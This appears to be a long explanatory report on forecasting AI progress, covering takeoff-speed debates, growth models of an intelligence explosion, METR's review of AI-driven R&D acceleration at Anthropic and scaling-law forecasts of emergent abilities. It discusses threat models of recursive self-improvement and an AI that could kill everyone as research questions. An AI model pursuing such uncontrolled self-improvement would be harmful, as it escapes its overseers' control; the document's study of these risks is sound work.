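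The claim that progress is steady in crowded fields can be tested only if the forecaster names the field and the measure beforehand. Otherwise, a believer in steady progress can explain away any jump by saying that it happened in a small, neglected field. For example, they could attribute a jump in computer Go in 2016 to how few people worked on it, even though AI as a whole was crowded.

Finally, progress is the sum of many contributions, and their variations partly cancel out. If one contribution typically varies by as much as its average size, the total of four independent contributions varies by about 50 per cent, and the total of a hundred by about 10 per cent. This assumes that no single contribution dwarfs the others. If a few discoveries matter a thousand times more than the rest, adding more small ones hardly smooths the curve. The steadiness of the ECI suggests that recent AI progress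 has mostly come from many contributions, none of them dominant, but it does not rule out a rare discovery that matters far more than the rest.

### Christiano's test

Christiano made the disagreement concrete with a test based on world output, the total value of everything the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without the earlier four-year one. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he gave a hard takeoff a 30 per cent chance.

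"Slow takeoff" is a misleading name. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3 per cent a year. The four-year doubling in Christiano's slow takeoff would require 19 per cent a year. AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had reserved "slow" for changes lasting decades or centuries, so Christiano's slow takeoff would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

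*A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates the point with arithmetic. It assumes that AI can do any human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The table adds the assumptions that human output grows by 3 per cent a year and that both outputs are 100 in year 4.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
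| 0 | 89 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 92 | 4 | 6% |
| 2 | 94 | 11 | 11% |
| 3 | 97 | 33 | 24% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 53% |
| 5 | 103 | 300 | 102% |

Total output goes from 90 to 200 in the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth, so this world meets the test for a slow takeoff. Yet AI, growing at a constant rate, goes from about 4 per cent of the economy to half of it in three years.

Tripling every year is close to the fastest that AI output could grow and still count as slow under Christiano's test. If it grew tenfold every year, its growth would be just as steady, but it would count as fast, because total output would have risen by only about a quarter in the four years before its first one-year doubling. A sudden jump in capability could also count as slow if businesses took years to adopt the new system. The test therefore measures how quickly AI changes the economy, and a panel can't use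 it to tell whether capability jumps.

Yudkowsky also objects to using economic output as a measure. He expects growth of perhaps 5 per cent a year until an AI kills everyone, with no boom first. One participant in the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* raises a milder objection, picking 1700 as the time when growth first seemed to be accelerating sharply and arguing that the point of no return had already passed. If the decisive events can come before the boom, output gives poor warning of them even where Christiano is right.

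### Lasting bottlenecks

Other people expect the pace to depend mainly on whatever AI cannot speed up. A project moves no faster than its slowest necessary part. If AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the project finishes ten times sooner:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

If AI can do only half the work, it can at most double the overall speed, however fast it does its half.

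Some bottlenecks limit AI capability itself. Developers need chips, electricity and time for experiments, and a system may have to learn certain skills through slow trial and error in the real world. Other bottlenecks limit only the effects of that capability. Yudkowsky's example is a vaccine that researchers can design in a day but regulators take far longer to approve, so designing it in an hour would help little. According to a comment on *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, an essay by the economist Eli Dourado, his doubts about AI's economic effects are no reason to expect capability itself to jump or to rise steadily.

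Christiano replies that much of the economy can still be improved, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and data centres. He also finds it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them. Getting round a bottleneck is extremely profitable, so anyone arguing for a permanent limit has to explain why neither people nor AI will find a way round today's obstacles. Delays of several years for approvals and power station construction are easy to believe, though, and a few years may be all the time a government needs to prepare.

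*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human review, separates disputes over AI capability, its spread through society and the speed of takeoff. A panel would be wise to do the same, because a member could easily expect AI capability to advance rapidly but adoption to be slow.

### Which predictions can people check already?

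The views differ most over events that have not happened. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if clearly due to AI, would fit Christiano's forecast much better than his own. It would also count against the view that bottlenecks will last. No such year has occurred, which is consistent with all three views so far.

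Christiano made several nearer-term predictions in 2021, with mixed results. He expected investment in AI to grow enormously, and it has. He also expected coding assistants to improve in small steps from a poor start, becoming more valuable each year. He was right that their value would grow, but much too cautious about how fast. As a rough guess for Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, he suggested revenue starting below $10 million a year and doubling annually, which gives at most $320 million after five years. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, cites a single source for Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion at the end of July. If even 1 per cent of that came from programming, Anthropic alone would be earning twice what Christiano's guess implied.

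He also expected competitors to erode the large markup on Nvidia's chips, which looks doubtful. *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, 2026) describes a company with plenty of customers, although sales figures do not measure the markup directly. This matters because the argument for steady progress relies on rivals catching up quickly with the leader.

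Yudkowsky's forecasts are harder to grade. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply in two years and most programmers adopted it. Christiano complained, fairly, that someone who expects almost anything should not claim credit afterwards when others turn out to be wrong.

They did manage to agree on one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A betting market on the question resolved as yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

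Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours his forecast by a factor of two. Christiano had said that losing the bet might raise his estimate of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. He had also warned that the bet was weak evidence on whether progress is continuous, because few people had invested in automated proof and there was almost no trend to extend.

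The IMO medals may not have been a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Christiano gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and that forecast has held up better.

*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. OpenAI's o3 model could do tasks that take people 20 minutes, with 80 per cent success. Allowing nine months of further progress, with a doubling every three months, gives 160 minutes, which is more than the average of 90 minutes contestants have per problem. The calculation was made after the result, with a doubling time chosen to suit mathematics, an objection raised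 in a reply on the same page. Still, the medal may have been close to a steady trend, even though Christiano, who believed in steady progress, did not expect it. Expecting steady progress is not enough to predict when AI will reach a particular milestone.

### How a steady curve takes people by surprise

Anyone who checks a fast-growing quantity only occasionally will see jumps in it. In the table above, someone who looks in year 1 finds that AI produces about 4 per cent of output and that growth is 6 per cent, which is high but not unheard of after a recession. If that person looks again in year 5, AI produces three-quarters of output. AI output has grown 81-fold in those four years, without any break in its trend.

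Companies add to this effect by releasing models in batches. Christiano expects usefulness to rise smoothly, with the size of each visible step depending on arbitrary decisions about when to release. A developer who tests a model every week may see gradual improvement, while the public sees nothing for six months and then a new product.

Expert panels are at particular risk because they report infrequently. At its recent pace, the ECI would rise by about 70 points in the five years between reports of the Stanford study, far more than it rose from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Sarma and colleagues think that even annual assessments will be too slow if AI's most consequential capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and they recommend following several indicators in real time.

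## Could AI that speeds up AI research cause a sudden acceleration?

A panel's forecasts depend on how fast AI improves, and AI systems that help to build their successors could change that pace. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, setting off what he called an "intelligence explosion".

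Good thought the explosion would certainly follow, but his argument doesn't account for the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last. If the difficulty rises faster than the machines' ability, progress will slow even though machines are doing all the work. Growth economics offers the sharper definition that some of the 2009 panelists wanted.

### When the feedback speeds up and when it fades

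In the 1990s the economist Charles Jones developed a growth model in which new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Forecasters now apply the same form to AI software:

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the quality of the software, meaning how much a system achieves with a given amount of computing power, and L is research effort. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but λ is probably below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

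While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, better software also means more research effort. The simplest assumption is that L rises in proportion to A, which turns the formula into

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β).

Growth then speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07. With β still at 0.5 but λ = 0.35, each doubling multiplies it by 2^(−0.15), or about 0.90.

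The table shows ten doublings for both cases and for a third with a much higher ratio. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. The first is assumed to take six months, so at a constant growth rate all ten would take five years.

| λ | β | λ/β | Growth rate after each doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | × 0.90 | 8.3 years | 17 months |
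| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | × 1.07 | 3.7 years | 3 months |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | × 1.41 | 1.7 years | 6 days |

A ratio just above 1 therefore gives an acceleration that people might take years to notice. An explosion of the kind Good had in mind needs a ratio that stays well above 1, but no software can keep improving without limit.

A ratio below 1 doesn't rule out a sudden speed-up either. When AI takes over the research, a company may be able to run enough copies of it to multiply its research effort tenfold almost at once. With λ = 0.35, the pace would rise to about 2.2 times its old level (10^0.35) before fading. Several years of progress could still arrive early, so a panel needs to estimate the size of the initial burst as well as the ratio.

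### What is the ratio?

When growth is steady, λ/β equals the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares growth in quality with growth in research effort for many industries. Keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s, but chips had improved so much that the ratio is still about 5. For the American economy as a whole, it is about a third.

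For software, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found ratios above 1 for some kinds of program and below 1 for others, including computer chess. For AI itself, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They guessed that fully automating AI research would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

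That range runs from feedback that fades quickly to feedback stronger than any in the table. The estimates are poor partly because nobody has a good count of the research effort behind AI software, and partly because labs added computing power and researchers at the same time, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

The main objection to the simple model is that AI research needs computing power as well as thought. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a thousand brilliant automated researchers may still have to wait for the same chips. Suppose that labour enters research input as L^0.58 and computing power as C^0.42. If the number of chips stays fixed, the exponent on labour falls from 0.6 to

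0.6 × 0.58 = 0.35.

This moves the company from the second row of the table to the first. Better software reduces the problem because researchers can run more small experiments on the same chips. It helps much less if the only informative experiments are nearly as large as the final model.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer that question with data from four AI developers. In their basic model, labour could largely replace computing power. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the leading edge, the two became complements, so a shortage of chips would hold up research. The answer depends on how large experiments have to be, which only the companies know.

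### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

There is now evidence about an earlier stage, in which AI helps human researchers but has not replaced them. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, the non-profit testing organisation, examined Anthropic's internal data, and on 5 November it published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and about fifteen interviews, but refused a few requests. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies give it access to their models.

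METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After a year at that rate, a company would be about eleven months ahead of its old trend. The gain over the old trend built up across several models, which indicates a faster pace rather than one large step.

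Anthropic had already reported a figure of 1.7 for its released models. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. Most of METR's alternative calculations also gave about 2, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

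The figure of 1.4 helps explain why the public ECI shows so little acceleration, with GPT-6 Astra almost exactly on trend in September. A company that is catching up with its rivals can double its pace without moving the frontier any faster, and METR lists an unusually slow start at Anthropic among the reasons its estimate may be too high. A panel should therefore not apply 1.9 to AI as a whole. But the public index leaves out models that companies keep private, and those models raised METR's estimate the most.

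### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not make the trend steeper. Anthropic had been increasing its compute for years, so that growth was already part of the old trend. Compute could have made the trend steeper only by growing faster than before, and METR had the company's figures to check whether it had.

Other causes are harder to exclude. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez's summary of the study for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. The trend also steepened at around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help, which is consistent with AI being a cause. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration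 by October 2026, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

If AI supplied 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. In the growth model, that takes about 2.5 times as much effective research effort as before if λ = 0.6, and nearly 5 times as much if λ = 0.35.

Anthropic's employees have claimed far more. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the estimate for an earlier model a few months before. If research effort had risen twelvefold, the pace should have risen by a factor of 4.4 with λ = 0.6, or 2.4 with λ = 0.35. Either the employees overestimate their gains or shortages elsewhere absorb much of them, and probably both. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought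 and one person's faster work doesn't necessarily speed up the company.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to infer the gain from output instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but every standard economic model he tried implied that researchers had become more than twice as productive. He had to assume that a line of code was worth as much as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs than people do. He notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

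Anthropic also estimates that Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If AI did that 26 per cent instantly and helped with nothing else, progress would be at most 1.35 times as fast. Most of the benefit must therefore come from help with work that people still lead, which is also what Anthropic's staff told METR. The share is a better guide to how close the company is to the growth model, where AI supplies all the effort, than to how much faster it is moving now.

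### Objections, and the evidence nobody else can see

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose argument Rodriguez reports, interprets the benchmark scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain, which makes a line fitted to the scores steeper than the underlying trend. After allowing for this gain, Ord finds progress only 1.4 times as fast.

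In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had already considered a similar explanation by May. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that the model was about five times as large. He thought such a gain would only bring future progress forward, and that Anthropic could not keep improving at that rate. This can be tested, because later models should return to the old slope after a one-off gain. Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to do so in April, but the newer internal models that METR saw did not. Ord's point still lowers the estimated speed-up, though even his own estimate is 40 per cent.

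A steeper trend does not prove that AI is improving AI, either. Epoch AI compared candidate curves on four measures and found strong evidence that progress had accelerated earlier on three of them, and it attributed this acceleration to reasoning models. Human researchers could cause another acceleration with a new idea. To tell the causes apart, an outsider would need to know where each gain at Anthropic came from.

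That is largely what Anthropic removed from the public report. Its agreement with METR allowed it to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the benchmark scores were never METR's main reason, only the part anyone could publish. He may well be right, but nobody outside can check this. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

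Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

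Public data offer a partial check on METR's result. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the data expecting to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it. The data cannot show whether messier work has sped up as much as tasks with clear answers. METR thinks the index could mislead in either direction. It favours tasks that are easy to mark, but it has also sometimes risen too slowly to reflect what the models could do in practice.

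### Is the feedback self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback was not self-sustaining, and METR's findings two months later are compatible with that judgement. Feedback is self-sustaining only if improvements in AI would keep progress going at the same rate without more people or chips. Anthropic was adding both throughout the study, so a doubled pace shows that AI helps a great deal, but not what would happen if the company stopped adding them.

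In the same month Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, published a paper on the intelligence explosion, a prospect most of the 2009 panel had doubted. Their co-authors included two senior company figures, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

METR found no bottleneck in ideas, computing power or data that seemed likely to stop progress over the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information arrived. Even the absence of a bottleneck would not be enough to cause an explosion. Rodriguez describes a sequence in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, three months and six weeks. In the growth model, the pace doubles only after software becomes a thousand times better if λ/β is 1.2, but after a fourfold improvement if the ratio is 3. Her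 sequence therefore needs a high ratio or a rapid increase in the share of research that AI does, and the public evidence establishes neither.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes. The threshold is met when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate, automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain, and further acceleration seems likely. It can also be met before such a doubling is observed, if Anthropic expects one.

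In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's uncertainty is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a rule that depends on the difference will be hard to apply.

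On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not disclose which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. Later that month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company can verify the original date or the 14-day wait. The delay is at least consistent with what Anthropic had told investors in October, when a false statement would have carried legal risk. It is short, though. At twice the old pace, six weeks would bring about as much progress as three months did before.

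### Did anyone foresee it?

Several well-informed people had expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate is well above that range even if AI caused only 80 per cent of the acceleration, and Greenblatt has since said that he was seriously wrong. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either, and Todd doubted in the spring that a feedback loop had begun.

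These forecasters had seen signs of it. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk noted, in remarks wunan quoted on an internet forum, that the model had nearly exhausted the company's tests of AI research ability. The model's heaviest users reported a median twofold productivity gain. Wijk thought there was very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration soon, but he suspected that the reported gains were inflated. Anthropic's staff later claimed a fourfold gain from Mythos. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from Redwood Research, argued that a real gain of that size would call for radically shorter forecasts, and asked Anthropic for the survey's wording and better evidence.

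It was reasonable to distrust the surveys, because people are bad at judging their own productivity, but it was a mistake to treat weak evidence of a large effect as evidence of a small one. In May, METR (2026) identified a related error in Anthropic's February risk report, which had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. METR later estimated that the acceleration had by then been under way for about seven months.

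*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, came closest. It placed a speed-up of about this size in early 2027, which was only a few months late. It gave no probability, so it is hard to know how much credit it deserves. Still, it identified the mechanism and the approximate date, and someone who had planned around it would have been better prepared than someone relying on Greenblatt's range.

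Anthropic had the best data of anyone but also recognised the change late. In its October filing, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Benchmark scores come after the research that produced them, so even a company that tracks its own models every week notices a speed-up late.

The study has also led to bolder forecasts. Greenblatt said it made him think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was much more likely within one or two years. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that companies will build it within a year.

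## Can a model's abilities be predicted before it is trained?

Forecasts of superintelligence concern AI as a whole, but a company about to train a model, or a government worried about it, wants to know what that particular model will be able to do. Developers can very accurately forecast a model's average error at guessing text before they train it. That figure is little help to anyone who wants to know whether the model will be able to write a computer virus.

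A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Its prediction error, or loss, is high if it gave little probability to the tokens that actually came next. Scaling laws link this error to the resources that developers put into training. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form as

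error = a/N^α + b/D^β + e.

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens of training text. The last term, e, is the error that would remain even with unlimited resources, because text is never fully predictable. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Developers train a series of small models, find the constants that best fit the results, and then enter the size of the model they want to build.

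Suppose e is 1.7, a small model has an error of 2.7, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the error above e by a tenth. Ten times the compute brings the error to 2.60, and a thousand times brings it to 2.43. The gains shrink, but they are regular. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits two formulas to 221 models with up to 4 billion parameters and uses them to predict the error of larger ones. The predictions are off by an average of 1.3 per cent with one formula and 0.8 per cent with the other. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, forecasts for a different set of models are off by 6 to 10 per cent with the better formula and by 22 per cent with a simpler one.

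### Why average error hides abilities

An ability that matters greatly to users can have almost no effect on a model's average error. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model goes from failing at sums to getting nearly all of them right, its error on those tokens might fall by 5, which lowers the average by 5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0005. In the example above, a tenfold increase in compute lowered the average by 0.10, so anyone who watched only the average would miss the improvement at sums.

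A lower error also does not reliably mean a better score on a given task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, plotted performance against error for 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as error fell on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, it was noisy, jumped, showed no trend, rose and fell, or got worse.

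Even the choice of text for measuring the error mattered. On one test of common sense, two collections of training text looked equally good when the error was measured on ordinary web pages, but one looked much better when it was measured on programming code. Small changes in set-up also mattered. On another common-sense test, performance followed a clean law in one study, but rose and fell in another that offered fewer answer choices. The figure of 39 per cent comes from one set of models and may rise as methods improve. For now, a forecaster has to show that a task scales predictably before relying on a forecast for it.

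### Emergent capabilities and harsh scoring

The abilities that are hardest to predict are called emergent. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute. Four- and five-digit addition required about thirteen times as much compute.

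Their best example is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single example. Its developers suspected a flaw in the design and proposed a different kind of network. Google's PaLM then beat chance with much the same design and about eight times the compute. Even GPT-3's developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a limit of the method, an easy mistake when every available score is at chance.

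Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came from how researchers scored the models. A score that counts only complete success behaves like the 20-step job that fails if any step does. With ten equally difficult steps, the chance of success is the accuracy per step to the power of ten:

0.80^10 = 0.11 and 0.99^10 = 0.90.

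| Accuracy per step | Complete success |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

When a model's accuracy on each step rises from 0.50 to 0.70, it has improved a great deal, but its score on the whole task barely moves. It then goes from usually failing the task to usually succeeding as its accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.99. If researchers give credit for each step, the jump disappears. Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility, and on six of their tasks they found that small models were giving more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance.

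This explains many of the jumps, but the harsh score is often the one that matters. A program with a fatal error in its tenth step doesn't run, and an intruder who completes nine steps out of ten has not reached the data. The gentler score can still give warning, as it could have for the simulated network attack in which Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 of 32 steps, but it has to be forecast precisely. Someone who expects 0.95 per step and gets 0.99 is off by only 0.04, but will have predicted 60 per cent success on a ten-step task instead of 90. Real steps also differ in difficulty, and a model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than the table implies.

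### Jumps that remain

Some jumps in ability remain even when the scoring can register small improvements. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models on the probability each model gave to the correct answer. They still saw abrupt improvement on two standard benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

Chance may be part of the reason. Training begins from random numbers, and researchers usually train only one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained hundreds of small networks from different random starts to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that could not. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most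 common result jumped. The two groups remained with a continuous score.

They found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters after erasing its last layer and retraining it 80 times. Some copies learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format, while others scored close to zero. Every copy of a model three times the size learned the format. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar randomness over the course of training, in models with up to 410 million parameters. The abilities appeared when a model learned which earlier words to attend to.

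If the same is true of the largest models, a forecast for a single training run should be a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance of the ability appearing. Chance probably matters less for abilities well within a model's capacity, since bigger models succeeded more consistently. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that experts still disagree about how predictable new abilities are. *Large Language Models and Emergence*, a 2025 review, says that nobody has conclusively verified that supposedly emergent abilities are new, general and unpredictable.

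### Learning from other people's models

One way to forecast an ability is to pool data from many families of models. A single family usually has only three to five sizes, and with so few points a steep but smooth curve looks like a sudden jump. Ruan and colleagues pooled 77 open models from 21 families. They reduced the models' scores on standard benchmarks to three combined scores, which account for about 97 per cent of the differences between the models. The first behaves like general ability, and the others reflect mainly reasoning and programming. Within a family, the combined scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, but families differ in how much capability they get from the same amount of compute.

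Ruan and colleagues forecast performance on harder tasks by fitting an S-shaped curve relating the combined scores to success on each task. They fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction. Performance on all four followed smooth curves, and the forecasts were much more accurate than ones based on compute alone. Forecasts based on weaker models were also good for GPT-4 on two collections of tasks for AI agents, though that test included only one or two held-out models.

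Their most convincing evidence came from models released after they published their formulas in May 2024, so nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit those models. By September they had checked the formulas against 20 such models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions held up well.

However, the method gives less advance warning than it seems to. It forecasts a model's performance on a harder task from its ordinary benchmark scores, which an untrained model does not have. A developer would first have to predict those scores from compute, using earlier models of the same family, and any error in that prediction would carry over into the final forecast.

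### Teaching small models the task

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on examples of a particular task. Snell and colleagues found that it brings out an ability in weaker models than would otherwise show it, and that more examples bring it out in weaker models still. Their method uses this pattern in reverse:

1. Take saved copies of a small model from different points in its training, all of which fail the task.
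2. Fine-tune the copies on different amounts of data, down to a few hundred examples.
3. For each amount, find the prediction error at which performance starts to rise.
4. Fit a curve to these points and extend it down to the handful of examples that a user would put in a prompt.

The end of the curve is the prediction error at which a model should begin to manage the task without fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats (the unit of prediction error) of the actual point.

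They then removed the later copies to see how early the forecast would have worked. The last column below converts their results into time for a company that quadruples its training compute every year.

| Benchmark | Lead in training compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
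| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 6 months |

Earlier forecasts failed, and on GSM8K one forecast failed between two that succeeded. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had forecast an ability using models with a thousandth of the compute, but those smaller models had already begun to show it.

An error of 0.1 nats can also mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve problems from APPS, a difficult programming test, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 had 70 billion, but they estimate that the two sizes are only about 0.15 nats apart. A forecast at that scale could therefore count as a success and still be wrong about the necessary size by a factor of two. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 that large, so nobody has been able to check the prediction.

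### Making the test easier

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, leave the small model as it is and give it help with the test. They show it part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words. Scores rise smoothly as the help increases, and extra help has much the same effect as extra scale. They therefore fit one formula to both, in which success is an S-shaped function of

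(β₁ × scale) + (β₂ × help) + β₃.

Small models that score near zero without help still provide plenty of data when they are given help. To make the forecast, the researchers enter the large model's scale and set the amount of help to zero.

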